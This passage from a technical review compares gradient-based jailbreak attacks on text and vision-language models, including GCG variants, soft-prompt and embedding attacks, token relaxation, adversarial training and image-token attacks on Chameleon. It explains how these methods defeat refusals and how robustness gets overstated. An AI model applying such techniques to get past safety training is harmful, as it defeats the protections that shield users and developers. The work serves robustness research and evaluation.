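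The two best methods were variants of GCG. PAL, which samples its candidates slightly differently, had an average rank of about 3 out of 14, and MAC, which carries gradient information over from earlier rounds, about 3.5. GCG averaged about 4.5. PAL's lead over GCG was statistically significant, but MAC's was not. Ranking the methods by how harmful the models' answers were gave nearly the same order. By rank, three years of refinement improved on GCG, but the best methods still use its basic design. Ranks don't show how large the improvement was.

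One of the 14 methods, RAL, works like PAL but replaces the gradient with random numbers, so it proposes replacements blindly and runs the model to find out which ones help. RAL's average rank was about 5, not significantly different from GCG's. PAL beat RAL, so the gradient carries some information, but apparently not much. This fits the five-word example in the first section, where the slope at "river" ranked the wrong word first. PGD on images, by contrast, relies on the gradient at every step.

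Text attacks were limited by their target replies and templates as well as by search. Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the search method fixed on Gemma 3 12B and changed other parts of the attack, then scored each suffix on 100 unseen requests. Attackers usually aim for a standard affirmative opening. Replacing this with a reply from a version of the same model that no longer refuses raised the median score by more than half. A human-written template gave the best results, with every suffix scoring above 60%. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute most of that success to the template rather than the optimization.

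The second comparison comes from *Claudini* (2026), which gave AI coding agents 33 published attack methods and had the agents write and tune new ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attack had to make it label a harmful message as safe. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 test messages. The best methods from two independent runs of the agents succeeded on 75% and 80%, with the same computation per attack.

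Another target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it to ignore instructions that a third party plants in its input. The attacker tried to make it answer with one chosen word. The best published method succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning, and the best agent-written methods succeeded 100% of the time. In 2023, ARCA and GBDA had made Vicuna produce a chosen word or phrase at most 8% of the time, while GCG made it output an exact text 88% of the time. The newer figures don't measure the same protection as the 2023 ones, because the word in the Meta-SecAlign test was harmless and the attack had to overcome a different kind of training.

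*Claudini* includes a modern counterpart to the brute-force test, in which an attacker uses 15 input tokens to make a model produce 10 tokens chosen at random. A solution should exist, because the input has room for the target and a short instruction to repeat it. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest published method reached an average loss of 4.02 on targets it had not seen, or 2.45 after automatic tuning. The best method written by agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. An agent running GPT-5.5 reached 0.04 after noticing that it could start the search from the target text. The researchers excluded this shortcut from the main comparison because it doesn't improve the search, but it confirms that near-perfect solutions existed that the published methods had not found.

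The agents mostly recombined parts of existing methods and adjusted their settings, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. This suggests that the published methods had room for improvement. So even in 2026, a low success rate for a published text attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

Defences can also look robust because the attacks used to test them are weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. On a subset of these tests, human participants collectively found a working attack every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Like the brute-force search on GPT-2, the human results showed that working attacks existed in cases the automated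 search missed.

### What remains of the gap

Text attacks have mostly caught up with image attacks in success rate when any compliant answer counts. In 2023, text attacks on LLaVA were already within about ten percentage points of most image attacks, and Lian and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.71% for their text attack across 26 open models. Image attacks still control the exact output better. With a budget of 4/255 or more, they made LLaVA repeat an exact sentence 94 to 100% of the time, whereas GCG produced exact texts 57 to 88% of the time. The random-token results show that published text methods still fell short in 2026. These comparisons span different models and judges because neither 2026 benchmark included an image attack.

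Text attacks still take much more computation than image attacks. A GCG attack in the original setup tries 256,000 candidate texts and runs the model on each. The 2023 image attacks on the same kinds of model took at most 500 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. Ben-Tov and Sharif timed GCG on Gemma 3 12B at about 60 minutes on one workstation GPU. A popular earlier implementation of the same algorithm took about 149 minutes, and they attribute the difference to engineering. The image attack on Qwen3-VL described in the previous section took about 112 seconds on two GPUs, or nearly four minutes of GPU time. The text attack therefore used roughly 16 to 40 times as much GPU time, although the models and goals were different.

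Counting arithmetic operations gives a similar ratio. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs two operations per parameter for each token it reads, and a backward run takes twice as many as a forward run. So 500 steps of PGD on an 8-billion-parameter model with 300 tokens of input would take about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations, leaving out the vision encoder. That is about a fortieth of what Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed for each text attack. These figures give no sign that the ratio has shrunk since 2023, when Qi and colleagues estimated it at about 12.

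The ratio depends on what the attacker wants. Zini and colleagues found that image attacks on Qwen2.5-VL get slower when the goal is demanding. Text attackers can spread the computation over many requests by reusing a suffix, as with the shared suffixes on Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. Some text methods also stop early. In the 14-method comparison, those that build the text one token at a time used less than a tenth of the allowed computation but ended with a higher loss than PAL and MAC.

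Text search also remains less reliable than image attacks. Nasr and colleagues describe existing automated text attacks as slow, expensive and in need of extensive tuning, and rate their own as less reliable than PGD is on images. Because they found gradient-based text attacks unreliable, they generally recommend searching over the text directly.

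## What happens when a text-only model is given continuous inputs?

Text attacks now defeat refusals about as often as image attacks, but they need much more computation. One way to test whether discrete tokens are the reason is to remove that constraint and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The attacker skips a text-only model's embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, and feeds the model vectors they choose.

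### Gradient descent on the embeddings

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, attacked the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat through its input embeddings. Like GCG, the attack raises the probability of a chosen affirmative opening. It updates the embeddings with the PGD step used for images, but omits the projection because the attacker sets no limit on how far the vectors may move. Every vector changes at every step, whereas GCG replaces one token per round. The attack needed 8.8 forward and backward passes on average and produced the intended opening for every request in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG.

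An embedding attack on a text-only model closely resembles an image attack. In MiniGPT-4, a picture becomes 32 soft tokens, which the unmodified Vicuna inside it reads alongside the user's words. An image attack on MiniGPT-4 is therefore an embedding attack on Vicuna, limited to the vectors that the vision encoder can produce from a picture. An attacker who sets the embeddings directly does not have this limit. *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) uses an image attack to build a text attack. It attaches a vision component to a text model, computes an image, and converts the resulting soft tokens into a small pool of candidate words for the text attack.

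Anyone can send a picture to a hosted chatbot that accepts images, but only someone who runs the model on their own machine can feed it arbitrary vectors.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, extended the test to four open models with 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama Guard, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe. They left the request unchanged and added a few free vectors after it, because changing the request's own embeddings risked degrading the answers. When they computed separate vectors for each request, the attack's cumulative success rate was 100% on every model, except on Vicuna when the attacker controlled only one vector, where it was 99.4%.

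The embedding attack took nine steps on average to get an affirmative opening, which Schwinn and colleagues describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable text attacks. That figure is roughly consistent with the compute each attack needs. Nine steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, take about as much compute as 27 runs of the model, while a full GCG attack runs the model on 256,000 candidates, nearly 10,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat favors the embedding attack, because it counts that attack's steps only up to the first success but counts GCG's entire budget.

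The vectors also worked on requests they had not been optimized for. When Schwinn and colleagues optimized one set of vectors on half of the requests and tested it on the other half, the cumulative success rate was close to 100% on every model. They also compared the attack with fine-tuning, which retrains the model's weights to remove its refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on a separate dataset of attempts to draw harmful answers from a model, optimized the vectors on 130 AdvBench requests, and tested both methods on the other 390. Fine-tuning reached 88.8% after 50 iterations. The embedding attack matched that after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90, without changing any weights.

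Giving the attacker more control did not always make the attack more successful. On Vicuna, the success rate of the shared vectors fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as more vectors were used. Similarly, image attacks on LLaVA worked less well on harmful requests with no limit on pixel changes than with a moderate one.

### How lenient is the 100%?

A cumulative score gives the attacker credit for any success over many attempts. If the model produces several answers to each of n requests, the score is

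CU = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

where δᵢ is 1 if at least one answer to request i succeeds and 0 otherwise. Schwinn and colleagues also scored the answer at the first step where the intended opening appeared, which allows only one attempt. In the case they discuss, this stricter score was 68.5%, and it rose to 100% when they queried the model repeatedly during the optimization. The case is probably Llama 2, the only model on which they found the stricter score to be considerably lower.

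The jump is not surprising, because repeated attempts can quickly raise a high success rate to 100%. If each attempt had an independent 68.5% chance of success, then after six attempts per request we would expect fewer than one of the 520 requests to have failed every time. Real attempts on the same request are not independent, so more would be needed.

Schwinn and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model correctly answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books. When Schwinn's group drew 100 varied answers to each question, without any attack, and counted any correct one, the score rose to 27.8%. The best embedding attack reached 30.9%. Researchers rarely score text attacks by counting any success among many attempts, so the fairer comparison for Llama 2 is between 68.5%, if that is the right model, and the 56%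 that Zou and colleagues reported for GCG.

The 2024 scores were also lenient because they counted any answer that contained none of a list of refusal phrases as a success. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as a success only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it harmful. On AdvBench, adding free vectors after the request, as in the 2024 attack, succeeded on 18 to 49% of requests across four models, while adjusting the embeddings of the request itself succeeded on 72 to 79%.

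On Llama 3.2, the added vectors had a success rate of 82.7% when measured by the absence of refusal phrases, but 18.1% when measured by the two judges. Many answers avoided refusing without giving harmful help. For instance, Li and colleagues found answers that drifted to a harmless subject or repeated the same few characters.

Strict scoring therefore shrinks the advantage of continuous attacks over text search. With the same judges, a per-request version of GCG succeeded on 8 to 38% of requests. The attack using added vectors had a success rate 10 to 17 percentage points higher than GCG's on three models and 5 points lower on Llama 3.2. The attack on the request's own embeddings exceeded GCG by 34 to 64 points, but it could try up to four times on each request, and the later attempts added 19 to 38 points when success was measured by refusal phrases. Continuous inputs make it very easy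 to get an affirmative opening, but a harmful answer doesn't always follow.

### What rounding to real words costs

If smoothness makes the attack easy, the advantage should shrink when the result has to be real text. Some attackers use a method called relaxation, which drops the requirement that each position hold one token. The input can then vary smoothly during the optimization, and the attackers round it to tokens afterwards.

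Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, replace the token at each position with a blend of the whole vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary gets a nonnegative share, and the shares add up to 1. Gradient descent adjusts the shares, and a projection restores these conditions after every step. A second projection concentrates the shares on fewer tokens, bringing the blend closer to a real token. After each step, the attack also picks the token with the largest share at every position, runs the model on the resulting text, and keeps the best text so far.

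In the five-word example from the first section, a blend of 40% "river", 40% "window" and 20% "candle" lies at (3, 1), where the loss is zero. The best single word, "window", has a loss of 9. A blend can therefore have zero loss even when every word in it has a high loss, but rounding the blend to a single word raises the loss to at least 9.

On Vicuna, the relaxed attack of Geisler and colleagues had an 87% success rate after 60 seconds of compute per request, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA, an older relaxation. All three rates come from checking for refusal phrases. The relaxed attack ran about 28 steps per second against 0.3 for GCG, so it took about 90 times as many steps for a slightly higher success rate. Smoothness makes each step fast, but most of the extra steps go into finding a blend of tokens that survives rounding. Geisler and colleagues write that effective real-token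 prompts appear much harder to find than relaxed ones. In a test on Falcon 7B Instruct, their projections narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to 10, but the attack could still take many steps to find a better text.

Careful control of the rounding error made a modest difference in their tests, although they credit it for the method's success. Adding the projection that concentrates the shares lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01. Most of the improvement over GBDA came from the choice of blend.

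In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) optimize the embeddings directly, then round each vector to the nearest token. They add a penalty to the loss that grows with each vector's squared distance from the vocabulary's average embedding. Most real tokens lie near that average, so the penalty reduces the damage from rounding. They tested 200 harmful requests per model and compared the method with a plain embedding attack rounded the same way. They counted an answer as a success only if one model classified it as harmful and relevant and another gave it a high harm score.

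| Model (7 billion parameters) | Plain embedding attack, rounded | Blended tokens | GCG | Embeddings held near the average, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5% | 7% | 10% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna | 14% | 18.5% | 21% | 48% |
| Falcon | 13% | 19% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral | 24.5% | 38.5% | 45% | 60.5% |
| MPT | 17% | 22.5% | 42% | 42% |

The plain embedding attack, which had scored 100% as free vectors, came last on every model once its vectors had to become words. Most of the gap between 100% and these figures comes from the judges, which were much stricter than a list of refusal phrases, rather than from rounding. Combining two papers gives a better estimate of rounding's effect. On AdvBench, free vectors drew harmful answers from Vicuna on 46% of requests and from Llama 2 on 49% in tests by Li and colleagues. After rounding, the figures were 12% and 8% in tests by Jacob Chacko and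 colleagues. The judges, the versions of Vicuna and the number of requests differed, so this is a rough comparison, but it suggests that rounding destroys about three quarters or more of the successes.

The other columns depend partly on the budget. Every method got 250 steps, half of GCG's usual number and far fewer than the roughly 1,700 the blended-token attack can take in a minute at its reported speed. The penalty column shows that an attacker can recover much of the rounding loss by planning for it, in a small fraction of GCG's running time.

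Rounding completely undoes the attack on the request's own embeddings. When Li and colleagues rounded their optimized vectors to the nearest tokens, they got back the original request, word for word, on every model. The changes that made the model comply existed only in the continuous vectors.

### Does training against continuous attacks protect against text?

Adversarial training means computing attacks during training and teaching the model to resist them. Developers of image classifiers have long done this with PGD, but doing it with GCG for a language model takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that learns to resist perturbed embeddings also resists token attacks. If it does, the two kinds of attack probably exploit a common weakness.

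For each harmful request q, they took its embeddings E(q) and searched for a perturbation δ that made a harmful answer y as likely as possible. No embedding could move further than a fixed distance, between a twentieth and a tenth of the average length of an embedding, which plays the part of the pixel budget. They then adjusted the model's weights to reduce

− log p(r | E(q) + δ) + log p(y | E(q) + δ)

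where r is a refusal. This makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under attack. One version of the method also trains on ordinary helpful conversations, and another penalizes drift from the original model, so that the model stays useful. Computing one attack took ten forward and ten backward passes. The earlier method, R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, needed 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. The whole training was at least 299 times cheaper.

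The protection carried over to text. Xhonneux and colleagues tested five small open models with GCG and two attacks that write more natural text. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Average robustness rose considerably on every model. On Phi-3-Mini, the version that penalizes drift stopped all three attacks on all 40 test requests. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after continuous training and 40% after R2D2.

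To check whether the training had made the models refuse more often for some unrelated reason, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on Gemma without computing any attacks, and robustness did not improve. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all variants of Gemma.

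Protection was also incomplete. PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral after they were trained with helpful conversations. This may be because a rewritten request can lie far from the original in embedding space, outside the small region the training covered. The models had also partly learned to respond to phrasing, since they tended to refuse commands worded like those in the training data but accept the same requests worded as polite questions.

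Later work has kept continuous training and tried to fix its weaknesses. *MixAT* (2025) combines continuous attacks with some made of real tokens, and according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this improves on continuous training at a similar running time. The improvement suggests that perturbed embeddings don't cover everything that text attacks exploit. The 2026 paper also cites recent theory on why embedding perturbations protect against jailbreaks in ordinary tokens, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still treats continuous training as the alternative that takes less compute than training on text attacks.

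Another defence, circuit breakers, trains a model to divert its internal states when they head toward harmful output. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that the method made text models more resistant to embedding attacks and a vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, more resistant to PGD attacks on images. This is consistent with both attacks exploiting the same weakness, but a defence that acts on internal states might also help against two separate weaknesses.

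The embedding result did not hold up against a stronger attack. The defence's developers had measured attack success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% on two protected models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports 100% on both, using a modified optimizer and several answers per attack. Allowing several answers again gives the attacker credit for repeated attempts. So a failed embedding attack, like a failed text search, is weak evidence of robustness.

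### Vectors the model never met in training

The embedding attack is easy on models that have no visual concepts, so visual concepts are not needed to explain easy attacks. The objection about unfamiliar input still applies. Schwinn and colleagues describe the vectors their first attack finds as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. A vision-language model has trained on soft tokens from ordinary pictures, so it might fail for some other reason.

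The results on real tokens weaken this objection. The blended-token attack ends with ordinary tokens, and it still got past Vicuna's refusals about as often as GCG did. Training on perturbed embeddings also made models more resistant to text attacks, which would be odd if those embeddings had exposed only a problem with unfamiliar vectors.

The attack on the request's own embeddings tests the concept explanation more directly, because under that explanation both the meaning and the refusal should survive small changes to the embeddings. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, most of the answers still addressed the original request, so the meaning mostly survived, but the refusal did not. Across two sets of requests, both judges found 64% of the answers to be harmful responses to the original request.

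Li and colleagues also take the fact that rounding recovers the original text as a sign that the changes were small. This is weaker evidence, since Khashabi and colleagues showed that vectors with very different effects can round to the same words. A better reason to think the vectors stayed close is that the loss penalized distance from the original embeddings.

Embedding attacks, like image attacks on vision-language models, rarely work on any model but the one used to compute them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested soft prompts (freely optimized vectors) on eight text models and found them effective only on the source model. The likely reason is that each model has its own embedding space, so the same vector means different things in different models. Text suffixes, which enter every model as words, transfer better. In this respect, image attacks look more like embedding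 attacks than text attacks, even though images, like words, can be given to any vision-language model.

These experiments can't rule out that visual concepts help make image attacks easier, because text-only models have none. They also change two things at once, letting the attacker adjust the input smoothly and giving the attacker far more freedom in choosing it. This is true even of the one-vector attacks, because a single token in Llama 2 is one of 32,000 entries, whereas a single soft token is 4,096 numbers that the attacker can set freely. Separating the two effects takes measurements that vary the number of values the attacker controls.

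## What happens when images are turned into discrete tokens?

The embedding attacks made text continuous, and the reverse experiment makes images discrete. This requires a vision-language model that reads an image as a sequence of vocabulary entries, such as Meta's Chameleon (2024). If the interface explanation is right, attacking Chameleon through images should be about as hard as attacking it through text.

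### How a picture becomes 1,024 vocabulary entries

Chameleon's image tokenizer starts like the vision encoders described earlier, with a network that turns pixels into vectors. A step called quantization then compares each vector with a learned list of vectors, the codebook, and passes on only the index of the nearest entry. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon, reports that a 512 by 512 image becomes 1,024 tokens, each from a codebook of 8,192 entries. These entries are part of the model's vocabulary of 65,536, so the model looks up an embedding for each image token just as it does for a word.

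*Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) describes the rest of the design, which largely follows Llama 2. Meta trained Chameleon from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text, images and code. Chameleon can both read and generate image tokens, and a decoder turns the generated tokens into a picture. Models like this, which combine text and images from the start, are called early-fusion models.

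Quantization discards most of the data in an image. One choice among 8,192 entries carries at most 13 bits, so the whole image reaches the language model as at most 13,312 bits, or about 1.7 kilobytes. The original pixels take up nearly 500 times as much. The quantized image can still carry far more information than the text an attacker usually adds, since twenty text tokens carry at most about 320 bits.

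### Why the gradient vanishes and how an attacker replaces it

Write hᵢ for the encoder's vector at position i and eₖ for codebook entry k. The tokenizer outputs

qᵢ = the k for which ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖ is smallest

Suppose the vectors are single numbers, the codebook entries are 0, 1 and 2, and the attacker's loss at entry c is (c − 2)². The encoder outputs 0.3, which rounds to 0, so the loss is 4. If a pixel change moves the output to 0.35, it still rounds to 0 and the loss stays at 4. The gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The token changes only when the output passes 0.5, and the loss then drops to 1.

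Attackers had already met this obstacle in image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied nine defences accepted at a machine-learning conference that year. Seven seemed robust because they left the attacker without a useful gradient, in some cases by inserting a step like the one above. The researchers got past six of the seven completely and the other partly.

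For steps that have no gradient, Athalye and colleagues run the real step when computing the output and replace it with a similar smooth function only when working backward. The simplest replacement, the straight-through estimator, treats the step as if its output equalled its input. In the example, the slope of the loss at entry 0 is −4, and the attacker applies that slope to the encoder's output. Because the slope is negative, the attacker raises the output. After enough small updates, the output passes 0.5 and then 1.5, and the loss falls to 0. Each slope is slightly wrong, but Athalye and colleagues found that the errors matter little over many updates.

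When they also used the smooth replacement for the forward computation, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another, because the attacker was then optimizing an input for a slightly different network. This warning matters for Chameleon.

### Images against text on Chameleon

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, applied the idea to the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon. They trained a small network to stand in for quantization. It takes each of the encoder's 1,024 vectors and predicts what the language model would have received from the tokenizer. One version outputs an embedding directly. The other outputs a probability for each vocabulary entry, and the model receives a blend of the embeddings weighted by those probabilities, much like the blended tokens Geisler and colleagues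 used for text.

The stand-in lets gradients reach the pixels again. The attack uses the PGD step without a perturbation budget, so the final image need not look like anything recognizable. Rando and colleagues computed a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests from a public benchmark. For comparison, they ran GCG, the text search of Zou and colleagues, with 20 tokens per request. One model judged whether each answer was harmful, and another judged whether it was a refusal.

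| Attack on Chameleon-7B | Harmful answers, stand-in in place | Harmful answers, real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 2.5% |
| Text search, 20 tokens | not applicable | 63.8% |
| Image, blended design | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Image, embedding design | 70.0% | 0.0% |

Rando and colleagues conclude from the first column of image results that images outperform text, but the difference is small. The better image attack succeeded on 57 of 80 requests (71.3%) and the text attack on 51 (63.8%). If the two sets of results were independent, the 7.5-point gap would have a standard error of about 7.4 points, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large. Both attacks faced the same 80 requests, so a request-by-request comparison might be more precise, but the published figures are totals.

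The image attacks also took less computation than the text attacks, though by a smaller factor than in the earlier comparisons. Both needed about 100 steps per success. The estimate counts the tokens the model processes and treats a backward pass as three times as much computation as a forward pass. Each image step runs one forward and one backward pass over 1,024 tokens, which comes to about 400,000 units over 100 steps. Each GCG step runs 512 forward passes and one backward pass over 20 tokens, for a stated total of 1,060,000 units over 100 steps. The ratio is about 2.7, which Rando and colleagues report as three.

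The text total is slightly too high because 100 backward passes over 20 tokens make 2,000 token operations, not 20,000. Correcting this lowers the ratio to about 2.5. A larger error is that the estimate counts only the tokens the attacker adds, although every pass must also process the user's request and the target reply. If those came to 50 tokens, GCG would process them 512 times per step and the ratio would rise to about 8, closer to the factor of 12 that Qi and colleagues estimated for MiniGPT-4.

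### Putting the real tokenizer back

The first column of image results comes from a version of Chameleon that nobody deploys, which received the stand-in's output instead of real image tokens while answering. In an ordinary copy, an attacker's image has to pass through the tokenizer. When Rando and colleagues restored the tokenizer, the success rate fell to 47.5% (38 of 80 requests) for the blended design, and every image from the embedding design failed.

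Both figures are below the 63.8% for text search. The 16-point gap between text and the better image attack is about twice its standard error, so it is stronger evidence than the 7.5-point lead for images, though still modest. The image attacker also had 1,024 tokens, compared with 20 for the text attacker.

With the stand-in in place, the experiment resembles embedding attacks on text-only models, because the language model receives vectors that need not match any vocabulary entry. Restoring the tokenizer has much the same effect as rounding an optimized embedding to the nearest word. Attacks made with the blended design survived this change better, probably because its stand-in was trained to pick the token the tokenizer would have chosen, so its output stayed closer to real tokens.

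The 72.5% success rate in the abstract comes from another test, in which one image was optimized on 10 requests and then had to work on 80 others. A shared text suffix reached 50.0%, so the image's lead was larger in this test. But the 72.5% is for the embedding design, whose images for single requests all failed with the real tokenizer. Rando and colleagues do not report separate results for the shared image with the stand-in removed.

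These results support the interface explanation. The model and its visual concepts were the same in both columns, so concepts can't account for the loss of 24 to 70 points. The concept explanation also predicts that images would keep their lead over text, and they did not.

The drop may overstate how much quantization hinders an attacker, because the attack was probably weaker than it could have been. Rando and colleagues appear to have used the stand-in for the forward computation during optimization, which Athalye and colleagues advised against. An attack that ran the real tokenizer forward and used the stand-in only for gradients would have optimized the images against the actual model. Athalye and colleagues also say that if an attack can change an image without limit and still succeeds less than 100% of the time, that is a sign that the optimizer is failing. Their rule is for classifiers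 and may not carry over exactly to harmful answers, but the attacks on Chameleon had no such limit and succeeded at most 72.5% of the time.

The attack was also sensitive to its setup. With the stand-in in place, the blended design's success rate ranged from 13.8% to 71.3% depending only on the target text. Across six values of one stand-in setting, it ranged from 12.9% to 71.3%, and the rate with the real tokenizer ranged from 0% to 47.5%. At two of those values, restoring the tokenizer made almost no difference (25.6% became 24.4%, and 34.7% became 36.0%). The loss from quantization therefore depends on tuning, and better tuning might shrink it. However, the main results use the best of the six values, and Rando and colleagues describe no similar tuning for GCG.

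GCG was also at a disadvantage. It ran for 200 rounds, compared with the 500 that Zou and colleagues used, and better text methods have appeared since. But GCG had been in use for a year, while the stand-in was the first attempt of its kind on a language model, so neither figure shows the limit of what an attacker could do.

Chameleon is also only one model family. Rando and colleagues found that it often refuses harmless instructions, so its refusals may not be typical. The attack images failed on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon, and a defence trained only on text blocked nearly all attacks on the smaller model.

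Quantization makes only the last step of image tokenization discontinuous, when the tokenizer replaces each of the encoder's vectors with the nearest codebook entry. An attacker who gives Chameleon an image still controls 786,432 colour values, and the vectors vary smoothly with them. With a good enough gradient estimate, the attacker can keep adjusting those values until a vector is closest to a different entry.

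### Later attacks on models that tokenize images

*Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) gave some reason to hope that discrete image tokens would make models more robust. It reports that image classifiers did better on seven sets of unfamiliar images when they received discrete tokens as well as pixels, but none of those images had been optimized to fool the classifier.

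Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, tested computed adversarial images. They call their study the first on the subject, although the 2024 attacks on Chameleon had already passed through such a tokenizer. Their main vision-language model, UniTok-MLLM, combines the UniTok image tokenizer with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

They ran two kinds of attack. One uses only the tokenizer and moves the encoder's vectors as far as possible from those of the original image:

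maximize ‖h₁(x + δ) − h₁(x)‖² + … + ‖h_T(x + δ) − h_T(x)‖²

Here x is the image, δ is the change to it, and T is the number of positions. The attacker measures the distance before quantization, so the calculation doesn't include the jumps. The other kind of attack computes gradients through the whole model and uses the straight-through estimator at the quantizer. For questions about images, this kind combined three attacks. One lowered the probability of the right answer, and the other two aimed for a fixed wrong answer.

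The table gives average accuracy on three sets of questions. The second row gives results after Bhagwatkar and colleagues retrained the tokenizer's encoder to keep its vectors stable under attack.

| UniTok-MLLM | No attack | Tokenizer-only attack, ε = 2/255 | Whole-model attack, ε = 2/255 | Whole-model attack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 66.9% | 39.2% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
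| Retrained tokenizer | 59.1% | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |

A pixel change of 2/255, which is hard to see, made the original model get about 85% of its previously correct answers wrong. The whole-model attack did much more damage than the tokenizer-only attack, so the approximate gradients passed back from the language model through the quantizer were still useful. A straight-through attack keeps the real quantizer in the forward computation, so these figures describe the model people would use.

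Models without image tokens do not look clearly easier to attack. In *FusionAudit*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked 18 open vision-language models, none of which uses one tokenizer for both images and text. A standard whole-model PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 turned between 32% and 82% of their correct answers into wrong ones. UniTok-MLLM lost a larger share with a quarter of that budget. The comparison is loose, because the questions differed and UniTok-MLLM faced three attacks instead of one, but it gives no sign that quantization protected UniTok-MLLM.

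FuseLIP, a smaller model that matches images with text, reads each picture as 128 tokens. With a budget of 4/255, the tokenizer-only attack replaced an average of 125 or 126 of them even when it failed to change the model's answer. Small pixel changes therefore push nearly every vector across a boundary into a different token, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that changing tokens is not enough for a successful attack. Many of the new tokens were probably close neighbours of the old ones, so the model could still recognize the picture.

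Much of the weakness lies in the tokenizer's encoder. Retraining the encoder in one pass over a standard image collection, without changing the codebook or the language model, raised accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 10.0% to 47.1%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by about eight points.

Audio models have the same structure. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) attacks the continuous vectors that come before any quantization, so that the same method can be used on speech models with or without discrete tokens.

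These results only partly match the Chameleon experiment. Quantization made attack images much less successful there, but UniTok-MLLM was easy to disrupt even with its quantizer in place. The attacks' different goals explain some of this gap, since a wrong answer is much easier to cause than a harmful one. The attacks also treated the forward computation differently, and UniTok's tokenizer is much more precise. It picks one entry from each of eight codebooks of 4,096 at every position, so a position can carry up to 96 bits, compared with 13 in Chameleon. With so many possible values, UniTok's output may behave less like words and more like stored pixels, where rounding does little to weaken an attack.

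Bhagwatkar and colleagues show a few examples of exact control, in which UniTok-MLLM captions a photograph with an unsafe sentence the attacker chose, under a perturbation budget of 4/255. They did not report a success rate, run a text attack, or test whether the model would answer requests it normally refuses. The main evidence on refusals therefore still comes from Chameleon. Zhang and colleagues left Chameleon out of their audit because its tokenizer handles text-heavy images poorly, and such images made up most of their test.

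The experiment could be repeated on other models. Rando and colleagues described Chameleon as the only open early-fusion family when they wrote, but *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) lists several models that turn images into discrete tokens, including Emu3, which its developers trained from scratch, and LaVIT, which builds on LLaMA. Running the same discrete search separately over 20 image tokens and 20 text tokens of one model would give a closer comparison, because neither attacker could take small steps and both would control the same number of positions.

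## Is it continuity, or the number of values the attacker controls?

Unlike text, an image gives the attacker very many values to set, and those values vary smoothly. The experiments with free vectors and with image tokens changed both properties together. Having more values to set should make it more likely that some input produces the desired output, and smoothness should make that input easier to find.

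### Counting the possible inputs

Qi and colleagues compared how many inputs an image attacker and a text attacker can choose from. Their images had 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 possible levels per value, which allows about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ different images. A text of 32 words, which fills as many positions in MiniGPT-4 as an image does, allows 10¹²⁸ combinations if the dictionary has 10,000 words.

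Such numbers are easier to compare in bits. A choice among N options carries log₂ N bits, so the image carries about 1.2 million bits (150,528 colour values of 8 bits each) and the text about 425. With Vicuna's actual vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the text would carry 479.

The image figure is an upper bound, because only 32 soft tokens reach the language model. MiniGPT-4's Q-Former outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers each. Even if the language model used 16 bits of every number, that would be about 390,000 bits, a third of the image figure. Many different images must therefore produce identical soft tokens.

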